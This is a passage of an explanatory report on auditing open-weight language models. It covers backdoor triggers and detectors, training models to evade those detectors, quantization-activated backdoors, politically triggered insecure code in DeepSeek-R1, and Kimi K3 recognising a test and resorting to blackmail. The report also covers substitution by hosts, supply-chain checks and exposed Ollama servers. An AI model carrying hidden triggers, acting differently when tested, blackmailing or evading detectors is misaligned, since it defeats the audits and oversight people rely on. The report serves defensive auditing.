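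Jailbreaks also make the ranking less reliable. On one model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues reply that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That is fair, but it gives the auditor a reason to reject the model without explaining what is wrong with it. They also built a backdoor that a search through tokens cannot find. It makes the model speak badly of one named person whenever he comes up. Because the trigger is the topic of conversation, a defender would already have to suspect that he was the target.

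Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find backdoor triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They started from the known bad behaviour and used the model's internals to work back to the trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Catching the trigger in use

Keenan and colleagues examine incoming requests instead of trying to verify the model beforehand. The defender needs the weights and a small set of trusted examples on which the model is known to work normally. Their method makes many slight changes to the weights and records how each change affects the loss on each trusted example. It does the same for a new input, treating the model's own answer as the correct one. An ordinary input depends on much the same weights as the trusted examples, so its loss tends to rise and fall with theirs, while the loss on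 a triggered input moves more independently.

The new method's accuracy is measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on language models with 2 and 8 billion weights. In one test, where the trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer, it scored 0.98, while the best of four detectors that read activations scored 0.76. The new method also scored 1.00 on a model trained specifically to hide its backdoor from detectors that read activations.

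These numbers are impressive, but they don't measure whether an auditor could detect a hidden trigger before release. The method can flag a triggered request when it arrives, and until then the defender learns nothing about whether a trigger exists. The defender also has to choose a threshold for flagging requests. Keenan and colleagues mention one that wrongly flags 5% of trusted examples. At that rate, a service would stop 50,000 of every million harmless requests. The method needs far more computation than reading activations does, and its performance on larger models is unknown. In image models, its rating fell from 0.93 when 5% of the training data was poisoned to 0.63 when only 0.1% was, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit.

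Even simple probes can do well on a backdoor that researchers already know about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes by MacDiarmid and colleagues that recognised triggered inputs to a sleeper agent with an AUROC above 0.99, although the data used to fit them did not contain the trigger. The researchers could check the probes because they knew the trigger. If a probe detects nothing in an unfamiliar model, the model may have no backdoor, or the probe may not work on it.

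### Attackers who prepare for detection

All these success rates come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, and the rates depend heavily on how the backdoors were planted. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how intensely they trained a model on poisoned data. Backdoors were significantly harder to detect when the training was either more aggressive or more conservative than usual.

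An attacker may also know how the detector works and train the model to evade it. Khilar's method compares a suspect model with a trusted copy of the base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions, then ranks every token by how unusually the suspect's weights respond to it. On two small models, it ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained backdoored models to keep that signal low. The method no longer recovered either of the two triggers tested, though the backdoors worked as well as before and the models were just as accurate on normal questions. Liu and Zou found a similar weakness in their own detector, which checks whether a model's explanation fits the text it was given. When the attacker manipulated the explanations too, extra checks helped but did not fully solve the problem.

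Backdoors also seem harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites work in which detection from the weights was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but fell to an AUROC of 0.65 at 7 billion. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many weights as the 7-billion-weight models. Detectors may well improve, and the existing ones are worth running because some attackers are careless. But a scan that finds nothing mainly lowers the probability of the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find.

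### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive names

Hidden behaviour can also arise without anyone planting it. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned groups or places that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each run five times with each of 121 versions of the operator's instructions, for a total of 30,250 answers. The plain version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer or place irrelevant to the task, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. Another language model scored the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person also scored, it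 identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time with the plain instructions and 27.2% of the time when the instructions placed the control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though its published rates work out at 43%. It also reports significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning. CrowdStrike had run the weights without DeepSeek's app or filters, so the refusals had to come from the weights.

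The evidence for the refusals is stronger than the evidence for insecure code. The Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable programs out of 250 answers, where the rate under the unaltered instructions would predict about 48. If that rate also rests on 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time, or in three or four of the 120 altered versions of the instructions. CrowdStrike says that several of the differences were statistically significant but not how it allowed for the number of comparisons, and it gives the rate for only one altered version. Still, chance would be no more likely to produce gaps for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong than for the American retailers and European carmakers that were also on the list.

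If the effect is real, there are at least two possible explanations. Somebody could have planted a backdoor by training R1 to sabotage code for certain customers, but CrowdStrike thinks this is unlikely. It finds it more plausible that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model learned to associate these names with bad things in general, which then affected its code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow matter causes bad behaviour in unrelated ones. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to tell which explanation is right.

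A customer in Tibet gets the same insecure program whether the behaviour was planted or is a side effect, but the difference matters to an auditor. A scanner like Microsoft's tries to extract the poisoned examples that a model with a planted backdoor may have memorised, and a side effect has no such examples. Attackers also usually want a backdoor to work nearly every time, whereas this side effect only raised the failure rate from 19% to 27%. To detect that difference reliably, a tester needs about 400 answers for each version of the instructions, and must already suspect that Tibet is worth testing. Asking the developer may not help either, because the developer may not know about the side effect.

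### What training data and records would add

DeepSeek's training data and records could do much to decide between these explanations. An auditor who had them could look for programming examples that pair the sensitive names with insecure code. If there were none, the auditor could train two smaller models, one with the political examples and one without, and see whether the difference in code security appeared. Neither check is possible with the weights alone. The records would also show who supplied each set of examples and, if the developer had saved intermediate checkpoints, when in training a behaviour first appeared.

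Access to the training data would not be enough to rule out a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a finding that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is nearly constant, even for large models, so the poisoned share shrinks as the training data grow. It is also hard to know what to search for. One of the ToxScreen backdoors responds to the name "Joe Biden", although the training examples contain only related phrases, such as "President Biden", from which the model generalised. In one model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned data can survive defences that inspect and filter it.

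The auditor also has to trust that the data are complete, because, as Hughes and colleagues note, an attacker might have deleted the poisoned examples. A replayable training run like Open-1B's would address this, since a missing example would change the result, but no model near the frontier offers one. The data are likely to be much more useful for ordinary side effects, which nobody has tried to hide.

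### Models that recognise tests

The calculation about 10,000 clean prompts also fails if a model can distinguish tests from real use. The test prompts are then not a fair sample of the requests the model will get, however carefully the auditor chooses the topics. In effect, any sign of being tested works as a trigger for good behaviour. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers are of this general type, depending on the model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular words, but their benchmark doesn't contain any.

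Agarwal's blackmail test of Kimi K3 showed that this is already a practical problem. K3 recognised the test, but that does not prove that it behaves worse when nobody is testing it. It may have resorted to blackmail because it treated the scenario as fiction. The result could therefore overstate or understate the danger, and repeating the same scenario won't show which.

More realistic tests help to some extent. A hospital that has the weights can run the model on past cases, inside the software its staff use, and such a test contains few clues that it is a test. A convincing opportunity for blackmail is much harder to stage. An auditor could also fit a probe to detect whether the model represents a conversation as a test, but the probe alone would not show whether this affects the model's answers.

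### Which limits closed models share

Most of these limits also apply to closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic can't read their own models' weights as they would read a program. Three million clean prompts give the same bound whoever runs them, and a model that recognises tests may recognise its developer's tests as well. Closed models can also acquire backdoors, because an attacker can plant poisoned pages on the public web and wait for a developer to train on them. An employee could insert a backdoor more directly.

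Outsiders are worse off with a closed model in some respects, because they cannot run Microsoft's scanner on it or compute the losses and gradients that the method of Keenan and colleagues requires. CrowdStrike could trace R1's refusals to the weights only because it had the weights. With a closed model, a filter on the developer's servers could have explained the refusals equally well.

The developer of a closed model has the training data and the records. It also sees the requests that people send, so it might notice if a trigger starts to circulate, whereas nobody can monitor every private copy of an open-weight model. Open-weight models are also exposed to an attack that closed ones mostly avoid. Anyone can download a clean model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload the result to a public repository, where it may look like any other derivative.

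## Whether the model in use is the model that was audited

An audit covers particular weights run with particular settings, and several companies may change both before a customer ever uses the model. Suppose an auditor examines a newly released open-weight model and publishes good results, and a bank later builds an assistant for its customers on it. On the way, the model might go through all of these steps:

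| Step | What changes | Does the audit still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Nothing, if the copy is genuine | Yes |
| Quantization | Software rounds the weights | Not without new tests |
| Fine-tuning | Training shifts the weights | Not without new tests |
| Merging | Someone blends the weights with another model's | Not without new tests |
| Renaming | The name | Yes, but people may not know which audit to look up |
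| Hosting by another company | The settings, and possibly the model itself | Only if the host runs what it advertises, with similar settings |
| Adding a system prompt and tools | The model's instructions and what it can do | To the weights, but not to the product |

### What a hash proves

The bank can check its download with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if the auditor publishes the hashes of the files it tested and the bank's copies have the same hashes, the bank has the same files, wherever it got them. The check has to include the chat template, the tokenizer and the configuration file, which also affect the model's answers.

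The bank has to get the expected hash from a trustworthy source, since an attacker who replaces a file on a download page can also replace the hash printed next to it. Signed releases address this problem because the developer signs the hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder approved those exact files. A file with a matching hash and a valid signature can still be unsafe, because any backdoor in the developer's original is also in an exact copy.

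Hashes also don't help when the model runs on someone else's server. The customer has no access to the file that produces the answers, so the host can quote the correct hash while running a different file.

### Quantization

A quantized copy never has the same hash as the original, so a mismatch does not show how much, if at all, its behaviour has changed. A common 4-bit method replaces each weight w with s × q + b, where q is a whole number from 0 to 15, and s and b are two 16-bit numbers shared by a group of 64 weights. This takes 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight. The copy takes up little more than a quarter of the original's space and is nearly as capable. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that people usually check only capability.

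In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether checking a quantized model's answer quality is enough to show that it is still safe, using 51 combinations of model and format built from six models with up to 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, answer quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods that accounted for only 11 of the 51 combinations. The largest drop was in a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model, whose main quality score rose by more than 8 points. Language models did all the grading, but all nine results held when a second model regraded a large sample.

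Kaya found that quantization can also make a model refuse more often. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights complied 45.0% of the time, and a 4-bit copy complied 34.8% of the time. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so the change was not simply an improvement. On a different test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of its answers, up from 18.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change on either test.

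To test whether any disturbance of the weights could cause these shifts, Kaya made random changes of the same size. These moved the results by up to several points in either direction but averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error also reversed the estimated shift. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, and the number of bits doesn't predict it. The popular Q4_K_M format left both affected models unchanged in Kaya's tests. In Kadadekar's tests, it moved refusal rates by less than 3 points, although Kadadekar's wider checks still rejected one of the six copies in that format.

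The 3-billion-weight Llama model appears in both papers. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's copy complied with fewer jailbreaks. The results don't contradict each other because the prompts were different, but someone who knows only that a file is "Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit" can't tell whether it refuses more or less often than the original.

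The bank would have to compare its own copy's rates with the original's over many prompts. Even 8-bit copies, whose overall rates barely changed, got a different verdict than the original did on 3% to 10% of prompts in one of Kaya's tests. The effects may be smaller in the largest models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites a finding that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods.

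Attackers can also exploit quantization. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized. Even a perfect behavioral test of the full-precision model would miss this.

### Fine-tuning and merging

If the bank fine-tunes the model on old customer conversations, the training loss measures only how well the model predicts those conversations. Unless they include refusals, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. A filter for toxic content doesn't help, because the examples contain none. Tse and colleagues warn that, besides deliberate removal, safeguards can erode by accident when a model is fine-tuned on common, harmless datasets.

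*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can lower or raise measured safety. Training for longer generally helped, but the result depended on the benchmark and the grader, so a company can easily choose, perhaps without meaning to, a test that its model passes. A better check is to repeat the original audit's tests on the fine-tuned model, which is feasible if the auditor published them.

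Merging combines two parent models without further training. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights, αA + (1 − α)B, usually from two derivatives of the same base model. A model's answers are not a simple sum of its weights, so the merged model doesn't behave like an average of its parents. It would need its own testing even if auditors had approved both parents.

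A bank that downloads a finished derivative may not be able to tell whether anyone has audited it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested popular derivatives from Hugging Face, and only some of their pages included safety notes.

### Renamed models

Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to longform.social's account of *Two Loops*, a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its foreword warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin.

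Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, was one of the companies the House committees examined. It released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and only later disclosed that it was built on Kimi, as Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5. An independent evaluation of K2.5 existed, but Composer's users had no reason to read it until the disclosure. Afterwards they could use it to learn which problems to look for, but not whether Anysphere's own training had removed those problems or added others. Composer 2 is proprietary, so outsiders can't compare its weights with Kimi's. Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", which is a concern about the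 models' origin, not a finding about Composer's behavior.

Outsiders can identify a derivative's base model more easily when the derivative is also public. People who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model funded partly by a government programme, found that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Anyone can edit a configuration file, but weights are harder to disguise because light fine-tuning leaves most of them close to their original values. Besides checking hashes and signatures, a platform like Hugging Face could compare each upload with well-known base models and flag derivatives whose uploaders had not named the base. These checks would not establish whether a derivative was safe.

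Hugging Face already publishes a basic lineage record called the model tree, which lists the known derivatives of each base model and relies largely on what uploaders declare. The two committees want a more thorough record, an AI bill of materials, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. In ordinary software, a bill of materials lists every component of a program. For the bank's assistant, it could name the base model and its hash, the fine-tuning data, the quantization method, and the company responsible for each change.

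Such a list would help most after someone discovered a flaw in a base model. Tse and colleagues note that a flaw in a popular base spreads to many applications at once. Downstream companies can't switch to a corrected version if they don't know which model they are using. But the list is only as reliable as the people who fill it in. A signature on each entry would show who made the claim, so customers would know whom to blame if it proved false.

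### When another company runs the model

The largest models need expensive hardware, so many customers rent access to them. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a rental service's model name as a claim, since the host could be running an older version, a cheaper substitute or a quantized copy. A host that charges the advertised model's price has a financial reason to do this. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites tests by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the audited Llama services deviated from the reference weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) cites evidence that deceptive claims are common enough to matter among "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to models.

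A deviation isn't proof of fraud. Hosts choose the temperature (a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens), the default instructions and the software that runs the model, usually without documenting any of it, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out. Its test relies on the public weights:

1. the auditor sends prompts to the host and collects the answers;
2. the auditor runs the genuine model over each answer and records the probability p that it would have given to every token;
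3. if the answers contain too many tokens with a very low p, a different model may have written them.

The auditor has to allow for temperature, because an honest host running the model at a high temperature also produces more unlikely tokens. A host can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If it does this for 10% of them, 30 test requests give a 96% chance of getting at least one answer from the substitute, by the same calculation as for rare failures. If it does this for 1%, the auditor needs about 300 requests for a 95% chance, and still has to spot the few substituted answers among hundreds of genuine ones.

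*One Token Is Enough* also cites work by Cai and colleagues, who found that simple comparisons of outputs fail because the outputs of honest services vary too. They argue for hardware attestation, in which a chip in the host's machine signs a statement of what is loaded. If the statement includes a hash of the weights, a remote customer can compare that hash with the auditor's and get much of the assurance a local user gets from hashing the file. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the host's setup.

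### System prompts, tools and DoorDash's checks

Even if every hash matches, the bank still has to write the assistant's instructions and connect it to customer accounts. The CrowdStrike tests suggest that an irrelevant detail in the instructions can affect how secure a model's code is. A model that can move money may also do something worse than give a bad answer. An audit that only tested the model in conversation provides little evidence about the mistakes it might make with tools.

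The delivery company DoorDash, another of the committees' cases, uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work in an internal code-review system and sends harder tasks to an American model, according to the Eastern Mirror. In Lawfare, Uren (2026) quotes DoorDash as treating "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted". The company also checks model files against cryptographic hashes, permits only secure file formats and uses several overlapping guardrails.

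This combination is sensible because the hashes protect against a substituted file, while the other measures limit the harm if the right file produces harmful behaviour. DoorDash therefore doesn't have to rely entirely on anybody's audit of Kimi. These other measures work best against harmful actions that a guardrail can recognise and block. If a code reviewer overlooks a vulnerability, there is no suspicious action to block. The description is DoorDash's own and doesn't show how well the checks work.

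Uren calls the committees' warning about risks that ordinary evaluations might miss "a bit handwavy" because it applies to any AI system, wherever it was made. The evidence on hidden behaviour supports Uren's point.

### Changes to closed models

If the bank uses a closed model instead, the developer can change the weights, the quantization, the filters or the hidden instructions without telling anyone. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) explains that users and outside auditors typically have to work out afterwards which model answered. Some developers sell access to dated versions that they promise to keep fixed. The bank can rerun the same prompts every week to look for changes, and it would probably notice one as large as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. It could easily miss a subtle change, and it has no file to hash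 or reference copy to compare.

Customers who rent an open-weight model from a host can't see what is running either, but anyone with enough hardware can run the public weights and compare the outputs with the host's. Closed developers could offer a similar check. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way for an auditor to verify the computation behind a provider's answers while the weights stay secret. The paper assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, so the method may miss one that cheats less often.

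Closed services have a shorter chain of companies between the audited model and the user, and the developer can fix a flaw for every customer at once. With open weights, the bank can get stronger evidence about what it is running, but it has to check the hashes, make its own quantized copy, and repeat the audit's tests on the finished assistant itself. Many companies rent access because they don't have the staff or hardware for that.

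## What running a model offline protects and what it does not

Even if a prompt is encrypted in transit, the computer running the model has to decrypt it before splitting it into tokens and running them through the weights. Who can read a user's data therefore depends mostly on whose computer runs the model, and with open weights it can be the user's own.

### One prompt in three arrangements

Suppose a doctor wants a model to summarise a letter about a patient. If the clinic uses a closed model through the developer's own service, the letter goes to servers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can read the letter, run it through filters and store it with the summary. The developer's policy determines how long it keeps them, and the developer can change that policy. Anthropic, for example, began requiring customers' data to be kept for 30 days for its Fable 5 model, according to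 its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company says the data help it study and stop jailbreaks, and admits that the change has real drawbacks with customers.

If the clinic instead rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, the host receives the letter and the model's developer normally does not. The host then has the technical powers that the developer had in the first case. The letter may also pass through another company, such as OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to companies that run the models.

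In the third arrangement, the clinic runs the model on a machine in its own building with no outside connection, and the letter stays there.

| | Developer's own service | Open-weight model on a third-party host | Self-hosted, no outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the prompt | The developer | The host, and any company that relays the request | Anyone with access to the machine |
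| Who can log use | The developer | The host and any relay | The user's organisation |
| Who can change the model | The developer | The host | The user's organisation |
| Who can cut off access | The developer, or a government that orders it to | The host, though others may offer the same model | Nobody from a distance |
| Who installs security fixes | The developer | The host | The user's organisation |

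A developer or host may promise in a contract to delete prompts immediately, and a large company has a reputation to protect, but the clinic can't observe whether the company keeps that promise. The clinic can check the third arrangement, because a machine with no network cable or wireless card can't send the letter anywhere.

### What isolation secures

Running a model offline protects a user's data from the model's developer almost completely. The weights are numbers used to turn one list of tokens into another, so any network connection has to come from the software around them. This is true wherever the model comes from, so a clinic could run a Chinese model offline without sending any data to China. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting among the benefits of open weights, along with a dependable base that providers can't change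 or withdraw.

A fixed version is useful to anyone who has to test a model before relying on it. If the clinic has checked a model's summaries of several hundred old letters, it can keep using that exact model for years. The developer of a closed model may retire the version the clinic tested, and the clinic would then have to repeat the tests on another version.

Continued access matters too. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. It disabled both models for every customer to comply, though its other models kept working. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,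 reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

An order to a developer can't disable copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A government could still order hosts to stop serving the model, or forbid its use altogether, which would leave the clinic with a working model it could not legally use. A private copy also doesn't guarantee access to the next version, and a copy that is never replaced would gradually fall behind newer models. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

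Continuity matters more when a model is hard to replace. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash told the committees it could switch most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately, but replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Suddenly losing a closed model in a system like that would be far more serious than losing a chatbot.

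### How much memory a model needs

The main obstacle to self-hosting is memory. For the model to run at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in fast memory, and the amount is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | 80 GB accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 16 | 16 GB | 1 |
| 8 billion weights | 4 | 4 GB | 1 (or an ordinary laptop) |
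| 70 billion weights | 16 | 140 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion weights | 4 | 35 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Large models run on specialised chips called accelerators, which commonly have 80 GB of memory. At 4 bits per weight, K3's weights take up 1,400 GB, so the weights alone need eighteen accelerators (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). The actual size is slightly larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's download page, gives the format as MXFP4, in which every 32 weights also share an 8-bit scale. That comes to 4.25 bits per weight, or about 1,490 GB, which needs nineteen accelerators. Compressing the weights to 2 bits each would damage the model and still leave 700 GB.

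K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, about 104 billion of them, or 52 GB. Nearly every layer contains 896 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. This saves a lot of computation but not memory, because the next token may use different experts. An owner could leave the weights on a disk and load them as needed, but a fast consumer drive reads about 7 GB a second, so loading 52 GB for each token would take around seven seconds, and a 500-token answer would take about an hour.

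The software also needs memory for the conversation. To avoid repeating work, it stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has processed. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that takes about 131 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens adds about 1 GB to the 4 GB of weights, and 128,000 tokens of documents add about 17 GB.

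Newer chips have more memory, and Moonshot's page lists K3 as compatible with a Dell server that uses Nvidia's B300 accelerators, but that is still data-centre equipment. The models people run on their own machines are usually much smaller. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of publicly accessible self-hosted servers, found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights. Of the formats it observed, 72% were 4-bit. These users can run their models themselves, but the models are weaker than K3, and the quantized copies may refuse more or less often than the originals that auditors tested.

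### Airbnb's Chinese models on American servers

Most people who want to use the largest open-weight models therefore rent access to them. The short-term rental company Airbnb uses a similar arrangement, although the sizes of its models are not public. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US service providers' infrastructure. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Qwen is one of 13 models behind the customer service agent, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

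Jones reported that when the House committees began their inquiry in April 2026, lawmakers were worried about American companies sharing large amounts of data with AI companies in China. Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes the response in May from Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, who said they were misunderstanding the technology: "We are not providing data to any Chinese companies." By November the committees had accepted much of his argument. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports their view that user data are much less likely to go directly to China when the models run in the United States. Airbnb also told the committees that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none.

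Chesky's argument is sound with regard to Alibaba, but guests' messages still pass through companies other than Airbnb. Airbnb said in a statement to Reuters, carried by the Hindustan Times, that it uses only approved US-based providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected". That protection depends on contracts and on the providers' security, and guests cannot check either. Airbnb could probably afford its own hardware with enough memory, but a host also provides specialist staff, spare capacity for busy periods and security fixes.

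### Behaviour that comes with the weights

The committees are also concerned about how the models behave, which American hosting doesn't address. The chairmen write that a company adopting a model also brings in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee on China, told Reuters that risks remain even if American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

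Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* tested China-linked models from ten companies in several languages and concluded that using Chinese chatbots increases people's exposure to official Chinese narratives. The effect extended beyond well-known forbidden subjects to subtle guidance on religion, culture and international relations. Some of this could come from filters on the developers' servers, which a downloaded model doesn't include, but CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 and traced its refusals to the weights themselves. Users can't trace such behaviour to its source without the training data, and NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists the size, collection and labelling of that model's training data as undisclosed.

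Isolation limits what a backdoor can do. A backdoor meant to send patients' records to an outsider needs a connection, which the isolated machine doesn't have. But one that makes the model write insecure code can still cause harm, because a programmer will copy the code into a product and put the product online. A wrong drug dose in a summary of a patient's letter is also just as harmful when the model runs offline.

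### Malicious files and faulty software

A model download can contain code that runs on the user's computer. Pickle, an older Python format for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding the model that the computer carries out when it loads the file, and an attacker can add malicious ones. Some models also come with separate program code that the user has to run. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and labels. A cautious organisation accepts only those formats and refuses to run bundled code that nobody has reviewed. It can also open new files first on a spare machine that holds no data.

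On an isolated machine, malicious code couldn't send the clinic's records anywhere, but it could delete or alter them. The US National Security Agency recommends using trusted sources, checking integrity, scanning for malware and patching, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*.

Safe file formats don't help if the program that reads them has a flaw. Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware, had a flaw in the code that loads model files. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, explains that a stranger who could reach an Ollama server over a network could read parts of its memory, which might include other users' conversations and the keys that give the server access to other services. The security company Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May 2026, with a severity score of 9.1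 out of 10.

Ollama had released a fix on 25 February, so people who updated promptly were protected. Everyone else spent ten weeks with a serious flaw that Cyera had not yet made public. NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates because the Windows updater had unpatched flaws of its own, so users who followed that advice had to install the fix by hand.

### Local servers that anyone can reach

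That attack can't reach a machine with no outside connection unless the attacker is already in the building. But many self-hosted machines are online, and some accept requests from anyone. Ollama has no built-in password check. Installed directly on a computer, it accepts requests only from that computer. Following the standard instructions for its Docker version, which comes packaged with everything it needs to run, opens it to every network the computer is on. Many tutorials also tell users to open it so they can use the model from another device.

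In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this leaves a server open to the internet. They scanned every older-style (IPv4) address for Ollama servers daily for a year. The number of servers that answered rose from 10,473 on the first day, in February 2025, to 16,059 on the last, in February 2026. Over the year, servers answered from 152,137 different addresses.

Other counts are higher. SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, and Cyera estimates that roughly 300,000 servers are exposed. Totals over many months can include the same machine more than once if its address changes, and 26.4% of the addresses in *Ollama in the Wild* responded on only one day. The daily figure better indicates how many servers are open at once, but it misses those on IPv6 addresses or non-standard ports and may include decoys that security researchers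 set up to observe attackers.

An open server undoes most of the benefits of self-hosting. Strangers can use the model at the owner's expense. Ollama's interface also lets them delete models or install new ones, so the owner no longer has a fixed version. If the model is connected to a collection of documents, a stranger may be able to learn what they contain by asking for a summary.

SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools and missing authentication the most severe risk, and found that over 48% of hosts advertised support for tools. That figure probably overstates the danger, because advertised support means that the model can generate tool calls, not that the owner has connected any tools.

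Owners rarely update these servers. For each of five known flaws, Xu, Li and colleagues identified the addresses running a version that predated the fix and checked them again on the final day. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Some of the missing servers may have upgraded and moved to another address, so the true upgrade rate could be higher. But the most common version over the year dated from 2024 and lacked the fix for a flaw that could let attackers run their own code on the server.

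An owner can easily restrict Ollama to its own computer or a private network, block outside access with a firewall, and put an encrypted gateway with a login in front of it for people who need remote access. Xu, Li and colleagues expect safer defaults and warnings from hosting companies to achieve more than contacting owners one by one, since ten companies' networks account for 47% of the exposure they observed. But hosting companies will not reach every owner. SentinelLABS traced 56% of its hosts to fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections, and there may be no hosting company to warn their owners.

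### Tools that reconnect the model

A clinic can also reconnect a local model to the internet by giving it tools. Suppose the model can search the web for drug interactions. It writes a query, which the software sends to a search company. If the query contains the patient's name and diagnosis, the company receives them, even though the model still runs on the clinic's own machine. Email, online calendars and cloud storage create the same problem, as does software that passes difficult questions to a larger model elsewhere.

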